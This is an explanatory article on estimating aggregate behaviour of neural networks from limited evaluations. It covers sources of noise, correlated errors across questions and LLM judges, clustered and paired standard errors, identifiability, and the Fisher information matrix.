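# Estimating the overall behaviour of neural networks from limited tests and correlated uncertainty

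## What is estimated, and from what evidence

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that improves the output. In a language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, the inputs and outputs are text. The developer of a language model can inspect all of its billions of weights, but cannot easily tell from them how often the model will solve an algebra problem or give dangerous advice. Developers mostly find this out by running an evaluation, which is a finite set of inputs with a rule for scoring the model's output on each.

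Evaluators usually want to estimate a summary quantity, also called an aggregate, which is a single number or distribution computed from the model's behaviour over many inputs. Its components may be weights, single test results or the model's chances of success on single questions. Analysts usually have only rough estimates of the components. For example, a model that answers a question correctly once might succeed on it 30% of the time or 99% of the time. An average over a thousand such questions can still be accurate to within a percentage point or two, because the errors in the components partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on how they are correlated. Some summary quantities cannot be estimated however many tests an evaluator runs, because the tests provide no information about them.

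A summary quantity such as accuracy has a definite value only once someone decides which inputs count and how often each occurs. These inputs and their frequencies make up the input distribution. Suppose a model solves 90% of school arithmetic problems and 40% of olympiad problems. The same model is 85% accurate if one problem in ten comes from an olympiad and 45% accurate if nine in ten do. *New Report*, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a guide to evaluation statistics in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a test's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's statisticians analysed 22 language models and found wider margins of error for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. A difference between two models may therefore be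 statistically reliable on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population.

### Four summary quantities

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a notation that covers most cases. He treats the questions of an evaluation as a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population", which is an input distribution under another name. The score on question $i$ is then

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i ,$$

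where $x_i$ is the average score the model would get over endless attempts at that question, and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of the one attempt it made. For questions marked simply right or wrong, $x_i$ is the success rate of the question: the probability that the model answers it correctly on one attempt.

Mean accuracy is the average of $x$ over the input distribution. A second quantity is the difference between two models' mean accuracies, which buyers and developers often act on.

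The distribution of success rates across questions gives more information than the mean alone. One model might always answer half of the questions correctly and never the other half, while another might have a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt. Both have a mean accuracy of 50%, but retrying greatly helps a user of the second model and doesn't help a user of the first.

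Another quantity to estimate is the probability of a rare failure, such as giving a harmful instruction to a user in distress. If the failure occurs on one in 100,000 inputs, a thousand independent tests will show no failures about 99% of the time.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The variance of an uncertain number is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation the estimate would have across repeated evaluations on fresh samples. For right-or-wrong scores on $n$ independently drawn questions with accuracy $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A score of 80% on 400 questions has a standard error of 2 percentage points.

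That figure already mixes two sources of uncertainty, the draw of the questions and the randomness in each answer. The variance of the estimated mean splits between them:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n} ,$$

with $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of the luck term on question $i$. Miller works out a case in which success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. There $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and the average of $\sigma_i^2$ is 1/6, so an evaluator who asks each question many times and averages the answers can remove two thirds of the variance. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions will reduce it.

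Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two parts data noise and prediction noise, and warns against the common shortcut of running the same questions several times and reporting the spread, because that spread contains no data noise. Suppose model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52, and each model always gives the same answer to the same question. Every rerun would show B ahead by two. But the number of questions A gets right would vary with a standard deviation of 5 across different draws of 100 questions, so the lead is no reason to prefer B. The shortcut is sound only when the listed questions are the only ones of interest, as with a driving-theory test whose questions are public.

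Randomness in the answers can still be sizeable. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports five runs of one answering method on the same 600 school mathematics problems, changing only the random seed. Mean accuracy was 79.11%, with a standard deviation of 1.08 points and a gap of 2.87 points between the best and worst runs. Doubling the computation used for the answers cut the standard deviation to 0.23 points. For comparison, the formula above gives a standard error of about 1.7 points for a single run on a fresh draw of 600 problems. Variation can also come from hardware that does not compute identically each time and from randomness in the environment where a model acts (*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*).

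Scoring adds its own errors, especially when another language model acts as judge. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, one judge graded the same 100 replies four times, at the setting meant to suppress its randomness, and passed 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them. The standard deviation of these counts is 4.7, about what one would expect from drawing 100 new questions each time. Changing the judge can also change how models rank. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), using a second judge barely changed the gap between two models under one style of prompt but reversed the order of two other models under another style.

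A consistent bias in a judge is worse than errors that vary from item to item, because adding more questions does not average it out. For example, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that model judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), published variance estimates for judge-scored evaluations, where they exist at all, are too small.

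The random seed used in training is another source of variation. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, so a second run of the same recipe yields a different network. Isolating this variation requires retraining with different seeds and testing each network on the same inputs. *SpanUQ* (2026) does this with five seeds for a small add-on network that flags uncertain passages in a language model's output. The add-on's score for separating doubtful passages from sound ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, averaged between 0.88 and 0.93 depending on the language model, with a standard deviation across seeds of at most 0.017. Retraining a small add-on takes little compute, but few developers have the resources to do the same with a large language model, and the add-on's stability is weak evidence of how much a large model would vary across seeds.

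The last issue is the gap between tested inputs and later ones. Survey statisticians call it coverage error when a sample leaves out part of the relevant population, and no standard error computed from the sample includes it. A Princeton comment on draft evaluation guidance, *NIST benchmark reliability*, points to a growing number of field reports in which AI agents performed differently in use than on benchmarks.

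### How errors combine in a sum

Every mean and every difference is a weighted sum of components, so its uncertainty depends on how the components vary together. The covariance of two uncertain numbers $X$ and $Y$ is the average product of their deviations from their means:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathrm{E}\big[(X-\mathrm{E}X)(Y-\mathrm{E}Y)\big] .$$

The covariance of two uncertain numbers is positive if their errors tend to be in the same direction, negative if they tend to be in opposite directions, and zero if they are independent. The covariance of a number with itself is its variance. Dividing the covariance of two numbers by the product of their standard deviations gives their correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

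Now take components $X_1, \dots, X_n$ with fixed weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ (multipliers in a sum, unrelated to the weights of a network). The deviation of the sum is the sum of the weighted deviations. Squaring it produces one product for every pair of components, and averaging each product gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i w_i X_i\Big) = \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j \,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j) .$$

The double sum runs over all pairs, including each component paired with itself. With equal positive weights, positive covariance widens the uncertainty of the total because the components' errors tend to go in the same direction and add up, while negative covariance narrows it because the errors tend to offset each other. A thousand test results contribute a thousand variances and 999,000 covariances, so even a small shared error, such as one that arises when many questions refer to the same passage of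 text, can dominate the sum.

In a difference between two scores, the weights are +1 and −1, so positive covariance lowers the variance instead of raising it as it does in a sum. Two models that find the same questions hard have positively correlated scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes the shared variation. If the two scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their difference is half what it would be if the models were tested on separate questions. Miller calls this kind of reduction "free" and recommends comparing models question by question wherever practical.

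### Two unknowns and one measured sum

The identity also holds when the variances describe an analyst's uncertainty rather than variation across repeated draws, though the result can look odd. Suppose two unknown numbers have independent normal (bell-shaped) distributions, each with a prior standard deviation of 10, which describes the analyst's uncertainty before any measurement. The analyst then measures only their sum, with an error of 0.1.

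Before the measurement, the sum and the difference each have variance 100 + 100 = 200, or a standard deviation of 14.1. They are independent, so measuring the sum gives no information about the difference. Afterwards, the variance of the sum is about 0.01 and that of the difference is still 200. Each unknown is half the sum plus or minus half the difference, so its variance is (0.01 + 200)/4, very nearly 50.

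| Quantity | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|
| Either unknown | 10 | 7.1 |
| Their sum | 14.1 | 0.1 |
| Their difference | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The covariance between the unknowns has gone from zero to (0.01 − 200)/4, about −50, and their correlation to −0.9999. If one is higher than estimated, the other must be lower by almost exactly as much. Someone who treated the two unknowns as independent, each with a standard deviation of 7.1, would calculate a standard deviation of 10 for their sum, a hundred times too high, and would underestimate the uncertainty of their difference.

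The sum of the two components is thus known very precisely, even though each component is poorly known. This precision does not extend to other combinations, because the evidence constrains only the sum. In model fitting, the sum is called a stiff combination and the difference a sloppy one. The plain average of the two unknowns has a standard deviation of 0.05, but a weighted average with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 has a standard deviation of 1.4.

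### Identifiability and shortage of data

Suppose the analyst repeats the measurement of the sum a million times, with independent errors. The uncertainty of the sum falls to 0.0001, but that of the difference stays at 14.1, its value under the prior, because any difference fits the measurements equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine its value, and non-identifiable if two different values would produce the same data. Here the sum is identifiable, but the difference and the two separate unknowns are not.

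The economist Tjalling Koopmans made this distinction in 1949. He proposed imagining that we already know the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can supply, and asking what would still be in doubt (recounted in Manski, 2026, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*). *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) puts the idea in a form that suits summary quantities. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every state of the world that would yield the data in hand, even if those states differ in every other way.

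A rare failure can be hard to measure simply because there are too few tests. If a model fails on one input in a million and an evaluator can sample freely from the input distribution, the failure rate is identifiable. Ten thousand tests will probably show no failure, but a hundred million would give a good estimate of the rate. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) distinguishes statistical problems like this one, which diminish as observations accumulate, from identification problems, which can be reduced only by stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

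A quantity is partially identified if the data confine it to a range that more data of the same kind cannot shrink to a point. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) defines that range, the identified set, as all the values compatible with both the model and the distribution of the observed data. Missing results are the standard example. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent a large number of tasks, a tenth of the runs crash before anyone can score them, and the agent succeeds in 80% of the rest. If every run had finished, the success rate would have been at least 0.9 × 80% = 72%, if all the crashed runs would have failed, and at most 82%, if all would have succeeded. Running more tasks does not narrow this ten-point range, because the number of crashes grows in proportion.

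The evaluator can get a single number, 80%, by assuming that crashes are unrelated to success. Manski considers assumptions of this type rarely credible outside well-run randomized experiments, and this one is doubtful because longer and harder tasks leave more time for a crash. He states as a law that inferences become less credible as their assumptions get stronger. Even the range of 72% to 82% rests on an assumption, though a harmless one, that a success rate lies between 0 and 1. Basse and Bojinov show that when results are missing for an outcome with no known limits, the mean could take any value.

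Covariances are often only partially identified. Suppose two developers report that their models scored 80% and 76% on the same 400 questions, and neither publishes the individual results. The share of questions that both models answered correctly could then be anything from 56% to 76%. If it is 76%, the standard error of the four-point difference is about 1 point, which makes the lead convincing. If it is 56%, the standard error is 3.3 points, and the lead could easily be chance. Question-by-question scores would determine the exact share, but a longer evaluation reported in the same way would leave the range as wide as before.

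## Averages over tests whose results are correlated

An evaluator with question-by-question scores can estimate the covariances between results and include them in the error bar of an average. Published error bars often omit these covariances, as if the questions were independent. This section starts with the independent case because the correlated cases modify its formula.

### Independent questions and repeated answers

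Suppose an evaluator draws $n$ questions independently from the input distribution, and the model answers each of them $K$ times. The variance of the mean score then splits as before, except that Miller divides the answer term by $K$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right) .$$

Repeated answers reduce only the second term, the randomness in the answers. In the earlier example of success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, asking every question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and asking six times reduces it by five ninths.

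Answers to the same question share that question's difficulty, so $n$ questions with $K$ answers each are not $nK$ independent tests. In the same example, with 100 questions and ten answers to each, the formula gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would give 1.6 percentage points.

Some evaluators lower the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to get a more stable score, but Miller advises against this. On true-or-false questions with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero turns every rate above one half into 1 and every rate below it into 0. This removes the randomness in the answers but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature, and at zero the evaluator can no longer reduce it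 by repeating the questions. If the model answers with a single token (a word or a piece of a word), a better method is to record the probability it assigns to the correct answer, which removes the variance due to random answers and leaves the variance between questions unchanged.

### Evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions

Evaluators usually calculate a 95% confidence interval by adding 1.96 standard errors to the measured accuracy and subtracting the same amount from it. The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which the central limit theorem justifies using because the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. If the approximation is good, about 95% of the intervals from many repeated evaluations will contain the true accuracy. The actual percentage is called the coverage.

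Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that coverage is too low on the small, specialised benchmarks that are now common, some of which have only 15 or 75 problems. They tested this on simulated evaluations with known true accuracies. They drew 100 accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed scores to see how much their average varies, also had coverage below 95%.

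The usual interval estimates its standard error from the observed score, and the estimate is poor when the score is close to 0 or 1. If a model answers 18 of 20 questions correctly, the standard error is 6.7 points and the interval runs from 77% to an impossible 103%. If it answers all 20 correctly, the interval has zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy $\theta$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score $\hat p$, with the standard error calculated from $\theta$ itself:

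$$|\hat p - \theta| \le 1.96\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n} .$$

For 18 correct answers out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval for the accuracy runs from 69.9% to 97.2%. The Bayesian alternative starts from a uniform prior, which treats all accuracies as equally likely before the test. After $S$ correct answers out of $n$, the posterior distribution for the accuracy is a beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+n-S$. For the same 18 out of 20, its middle 95% runs from 69.6% to 97.0%.

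In the simulations, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage for small evaluations with grouped questions. The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods, because the true accuracies were drawn from the same uniform distribution that was used as the prior. When Bowyer and colleagues changed that distribution, Bayesian coverage was generally still at least as high as that of the usual interval. They decline to give a number of questions above which the usual interval is safe, because it depends on the context. But coverage of 92.5% instead of the intended 95% is a fairly small error compared with what can happen when an evaluator ignores correlation.

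### Questions that share a source

Take $n$ results that each have variance $s^2$, and suppose that every pair has the same correlation $r$. The double sum for the variance of a total then contains $n$ variances of $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r s^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\, r s^2}{n^2} = \frac{s^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)r\big) .$$

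As $n$ grows, the variance of the average approaches $r s^2$ rather than zero. For a model with 70% accuracy, $s^2$ is 0.21, so even a correlation of 0.01 keeps the standard error above $\sqrt{0.0021}$, or 4.6 percentage points, however many questions the evaluator adds.

Survey statisticians call the factor $1+(n-1)r$ the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective number of tests, which is the number of independent tests that would be equally precise:

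$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r} .$$

Its upper limit is $1/r$, which is 100 when $r$ is 0.01.

In many benchmarks the correlation exists only within groups, such as questions about the same passage of text. If the groups are independent and each contains $m$ questions, most covariances are zero and the design effect is $1+(m-1)r$. For 1,000 questions in 100 groups of ten, with an accuracy of 70% and a within-group correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$. The effective number of tests is then 1,000/3.7, or about 270, and the standard error rises from 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points.

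Writing ten more questions about each passage would raise the effective number only to about 300, and no number of extra questions on these passages could raise it above 333. Adding 100 new passages with ten questions each would raise it to 540.

Miller recommends a clustered standard error for such benchmarks. It doesn't require the analyst to know $r$ or to assume that it is the same in every group. The analyst first adds up, within each group $c$, how far the score on each question lies above or below the overall mean. With $D_c$ for that total and $n$ for the number of questions, the formula is

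$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}}{n} .$$

If a model tends to do well or badly on whole passages, the deviations within a passage add up instead of cancelling, so the clustered standard error is larger than the ordinary one.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column follows from his ratios.

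| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Effective number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but gives nearly three times as many effective tests. The ratio for MGSM implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem, close to the value in the worked case.

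Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the theory against the observed spread of scores. One of the benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, contains many school mathematics problems made from each of its templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from it, varied how many templates they came from, and recorded a small mathematics model's score on each set.

| Templates × variants of each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
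|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the actual spread more than tripled. Resampling whole templates, which works on the same principle as the clustered standard error, helped a great deal, but with ten templates the intervals were still too narrow because a few groups give little information about how much groups differ. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the corresponding interval contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two repositories, and never when they came from one.

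Qiu's solution is to estimate the within-group correlation from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and to widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the resulting design effect. On the concentrated GSM-Symbolic samples, this brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for the average success rate on a single attempt. For the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, coverage was still as low as 76%.

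The correlation between SWE-bench tasks from the same repository is much weaker, around 0.035. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories give about the same precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Results can be highly correlated within groups even when the questions don't share a source. Qiu also grouped the problems of a mathematics benchmark by subject and difficulty, and found a correlation of 0.40 within groups. The design effect predicted the spread fairly well when each sample was made up of whole groups, so that some samples had more hard problems than others. When every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, the ordinary interval was wide enough. An evaluator should therefore estimate the correlation that remains after holding constant whatever the input distribution holds constant.

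### Two models on the same questions

Correlation makes a comparison more precise when two models answer the same questions. If $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between their scores across questions, Miller's paired formula is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\, r_{AB}\, \mathrm{SE}_A\, \mathrm{SE}_B} .$$

Suppose model A answers 70% of 1,000 independent questions correctly, model B answers 67% of the same questions correctly, and the correlation between their results on each question is 0.5. The standard errors of the two scores are 1.45 and 1.49 points. Ignoring the correlation gives a standard error of 2.08 points for the difference and a 95% interval from −1.1 to 7.1 points. The paired formula gives a standard error of 1.47 points and an interval from 0.1 to 5.9 points, which excludes zero.

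These figures imply that both models are right on 577 questions and both are wrong on 207. The difference between their scores therefore depends only on the other 216, of which A alone answers 123 correctly and B alone answers 93.

If the two scores have equal standard errors, their difference has a smaller standard error than either score only when the correlation exceeds 0.5. At a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the difference in this example would be 1.14 points. Pairing can help more when questions come in groups. In the earlier case of 100 passages, a score of 70% had a standard error of 2.8 points, largely because some passages are easier than others. Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes much of that variation. If the question-by-question differences had a within-passage correlation of only 0.05, the standard error of the difference between the scores would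 be about 1.8 points.

Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in the answers, because the random variation in one model's answers to a question is independent of the other's. Wang finds that pairing can let evaluators detect differences several times smaller, especially where this randomness is larger than the noise from the choice of questions. An evaluator can then average away much of the remaining noise by having each model answer each question several times.

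Miller's sample-size formula shows how much repeated answers can save. Let $\omega^2$ be the variance, across questions, of the difference between the models' success rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \frac{\omega^2 + \mathrm{E}[\sigma_A^2]/K + \mathrm{E}[\sigma_B^2]/K}{\delta^2}$$

questions. With evenly spread success rates that have a correlation of 0.5 between the models, detecting a three-point difference takes about 3,600 questions with one answer each, or about 1,000 with ten answers each. With no randomness in the answers it would take about 730. Miller's own figure for this last case is 969, because he uses 1/9 for $\omega^2$ where his assumptions give 1/12.

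Evaluators can use the paired formula only if they have the results on individual questions. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not statistically significant after a correction for the 36 possible comparisons. Only total scores were public, so the analysis had to treat the models' results as independent. A paired analysis might have found some of those gaps significant.

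### Panels of judges and teams of models

Many evaluators have several language models judge each output and take a majority vote, hoping that the judges' errors will cancel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families. For each of 1,000 items, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of those people.

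The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of votes is $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$. At that correlation, a panel of any size would have no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

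The majority vote was correct on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli simulated judges with the same error rates whose errors were correlated only through item difficulty, which had three levels. Their majority vote was correct about 94% of the time.

Some of the measured correlation may come from the choice of items. People disagreed strongly on a third of them, and judges that shared a reasonable minority view would count as sharing an error. But the effective number was also 2.0 on a different task, in which the judges chose the better of two replies. Human annotators had an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three sentence datasets, well above that of the language models.

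Judges choose between a few labels, so their errors can only outvote one another. Numerical estimates can be too high or too low, which gives averaging a better chance. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models and measured each error in powers of ten. For answer $k$ to question $j$, they wrote the error as

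$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the model's average error over all questions, $c_j$ is the additional error that all its answers to question $j$ share, and $u_{jk}$ is the error specific to one answer.

In the median model, the shared part $c_j$ accounted for 90.6% of the variance. Thirty answers from one model were therefore equivalent to about $30/(1+29 \times 0.906) = 1.1$ independent answers. Averaging them reduced the typical error by 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

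Different models also tended to make the same errors. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this trend accounted for a median of only 17% of the variance of $c_j$. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed it, the models' errors on individual questions were still correlated with one another at 0.60 to 0.69. The cause could be similar training text, ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key, though an audit suggested that mistakes in the key were not the main cause.

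When copies of a model could see and revise one another's answers, the spread within teams of five fell by 93%, but the variance of $c_j$ changed by less than 1%. The copies' closer agreement was therefore not evidence that they were accurate. The models had at most 72 billion weights and could not reason at length before answering, so the figures may not apply to larger reasoning models.

These errors matter less for an average over many questions than for the answer to any one of them. By definition, the deviations $c_j$ average to zero over the whole benchmark, which leaves the overall bias $\mu$. In the main experiment, the estimated bias was positive for every model, so combining models did not make it smaller. Judges' errors also largely cancel over thousands of items if they favour passing as often as failing, but a shared tendency to pass items does not cancel. In Kohli's data, the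 judges chose "contradiction" too often, which produced about half of the unanimous errors.

### One judge asked many times

A cheaper practice is to ask one judge about the same item several times. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Each model judged whether each of 250 proposed answers to reasoning questions was correct, ten times under each of three prompts. On the 150 answers of the easier set, the correlation between repeated judgments was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

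Analysts sometimes use repeated judgments to estimate a judge's error rates without human labels. They assume that the judge accepts every correct answer with one fixed probability and every incorrect answer with another, and that repeated judgments of the same answer are independent. If the judge assesses each answer ten times, the number of acceptances then follows one binomial distribution for correct answers and another for incorrect answers. The analysts estimate the two acceptance probabilities and the share of correct answers by finding the values that best fit the counts.

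The binomial model fails because a judge is more likely to accept some incorrect answers than others. Suppose it accepts 20% of incorrect answers. If its judgments were independent, it would accept a given incorrect answer all ten times with probability $0.2^{10}$, about one in ten million. But if it always accepts the same fifth of the incorrect answers, it will accept one in five of them all ten times. An analyst who fits the binomial model will conclude that answers with ten acceptances must be correct, and will estimate a false acceptance rate close to zero.

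Zhang and Martinez found this error throughout their data. They fitted the model in 42 settings, each a combination of judge, prompt and set of items. The model's 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from human labels. The model also underestimated the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates in every setting, by a median of 31 percentage points.

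Their alternative is a beta-binomial model, in which each item has its own acceptance probability, drawn from a beta distribution. One extra parameter describes the correlation between judgments of the same item. The new intervals contained the false acceptance rate in 19 of 21 settings on the easier set, but in only 12 of 21 on the harder set. Most of the misses on the harder set came from judges that were no more likely to accept correct answers than incorrect ones.

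The model also needs at least five judgments per item, and even then it works poorly when the correlation is very high. In simulations with ten judgments per item and a correlation of 0.9, its 95% intervals for the total error rate contained the true value only 36% of the time.

When the correlation is exactly 1, the error rates cannot be identified from the data. Suppose a judge accepts half of the answers and always repeats its verdicts. It could be a perfect judge of a set in which half of the answers are correct, or it could wrongly reject 20% of the correct answers and wrongly accept 20% of the incorrect ones. The data would look the same however often the evaluator repeated the questions.

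### Which covariance each remedy reduces

Adding items reduces errors that vary independently between items or groups. It does not reduce the error from a judge's general leniency, which creates a positive covariance between the scores of every pair of items. *CyclicJudge* (2026) separates these sources of variance on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation tasks that judges score from 1 to 10. Differences between tasks were the largest source of variance in a single score. Averaging over the 80 tasks divides that variance by 80 but does not reduce the variance from the choice of judge if one judge does all the scoring. The variance from the choice of judge made up more than 94% of the variance of the benchmark score.

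Averaging more calls to the same judge reduces only the randomness between calls, though this can still be worth doing. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in judges' scores arose between repeated calls on the same question, and averaging ten calls would cut that part to about a tenth of its size. The other 55.3% reflects stable differences between items, which may include mistakes that the judge makes consistently.

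Adding judges reduces the effect of errors specific to each judge. Most of the gain comes from the first few judges. In Kohli's experiment, five judges gave 1.96 effective votes, and the other four added only 0.22. Giving better judges more weight, or using a statistical model to combine the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

Choosing judges or models that make different mistakes lowers the correlation, which raises the upper limit on the effective number. But adding a less accurate model can increase the error more than its diversity reduces it. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than the average for teams of copies of a single model. None of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

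Other design choices also affect all of an evaluation's results together. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, averaging over items, prompt wordings and repeated runs reduces the variance from each. The effects of the temperature, the model and the scoring method remain unless the evaluator varies them too. An evaluator who cannot do so should report how much the score depends on them.

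Human labels provide an outside measurement, so they can reveal an error that all the judges share. Zhang and Martinez added labels for 10% of the items to their beta-binomial model. Where the judge was more likely to accept correct answers than incorrect ones, the average error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 12.2 to 2.7 points. They chose the labelled items so that the share of correct ones was close to the full sample's, which makes the gain look larger than it would with random selection. The labels did not improve the verdicts on individual unlabelled items.

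A simpler method is to subtract the judge's average error on a random labelled sample from its average score on the rest. The correction is itself a paired difference, so its precision depends on how closely the judge and the human labels agree. Suppose a judge passes about 70% of 5,000 outputs, and people label another 200 that the judge also scores. If the two disagree on 15% of these, with errors equally common in both directions, the variance of the corrected estimate is

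$$\frac{0.21}{5000} + \frac{0.15}{200} \approx 0.00079 ,$$

which corresponds to a standard error of 2.8 points. The 200 human labels alone would give 3.2 points, and matching the corrected estimate without a judge would take about 265 labels. The judge thus saves a quarter of the labelling. Kohli cites a theoretical limit on such savings, which Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025: if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

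## Uncertain parameters and well-determined predictions

Errors in a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network) can cancel in a prediction, just as errors in test results can cancel in an average. A model can therefore predict well even when almost every parameter is very uncertain. Statisticians work out how much the errors cancel using the Fisher information matrix, a table of numbers that describes how tightly a set of measurements constrains each combination of parameters.

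### The Fisher information matrix

Suppose a model with parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_p$ predicts the values $f_1, \dots, f_N$ of $N$ measurements, and each measurement has an independent normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The entry of the Fisher information matrix $F$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$F_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial \theta_i}\, \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial \theta_j} .$$

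The derivative $\partial f_k / \partial \theta_i$ is the rate at which the predicted value $f_k$ changes as parameter $\theta_i$ changes. If an analyst changes the parameters by small amounts $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_p)$, the number $\delta^T F \delta = \sum_i \sum_j \delta_i \delta_j F_{ij}$ is the sum of the squared changes in the predicted values, with each change measured in units of $\sigma$. The analyst can hardly distinguish the new parameters from the old ones using the measurements if this sum is well below 1, but can do so easily if it is 30.

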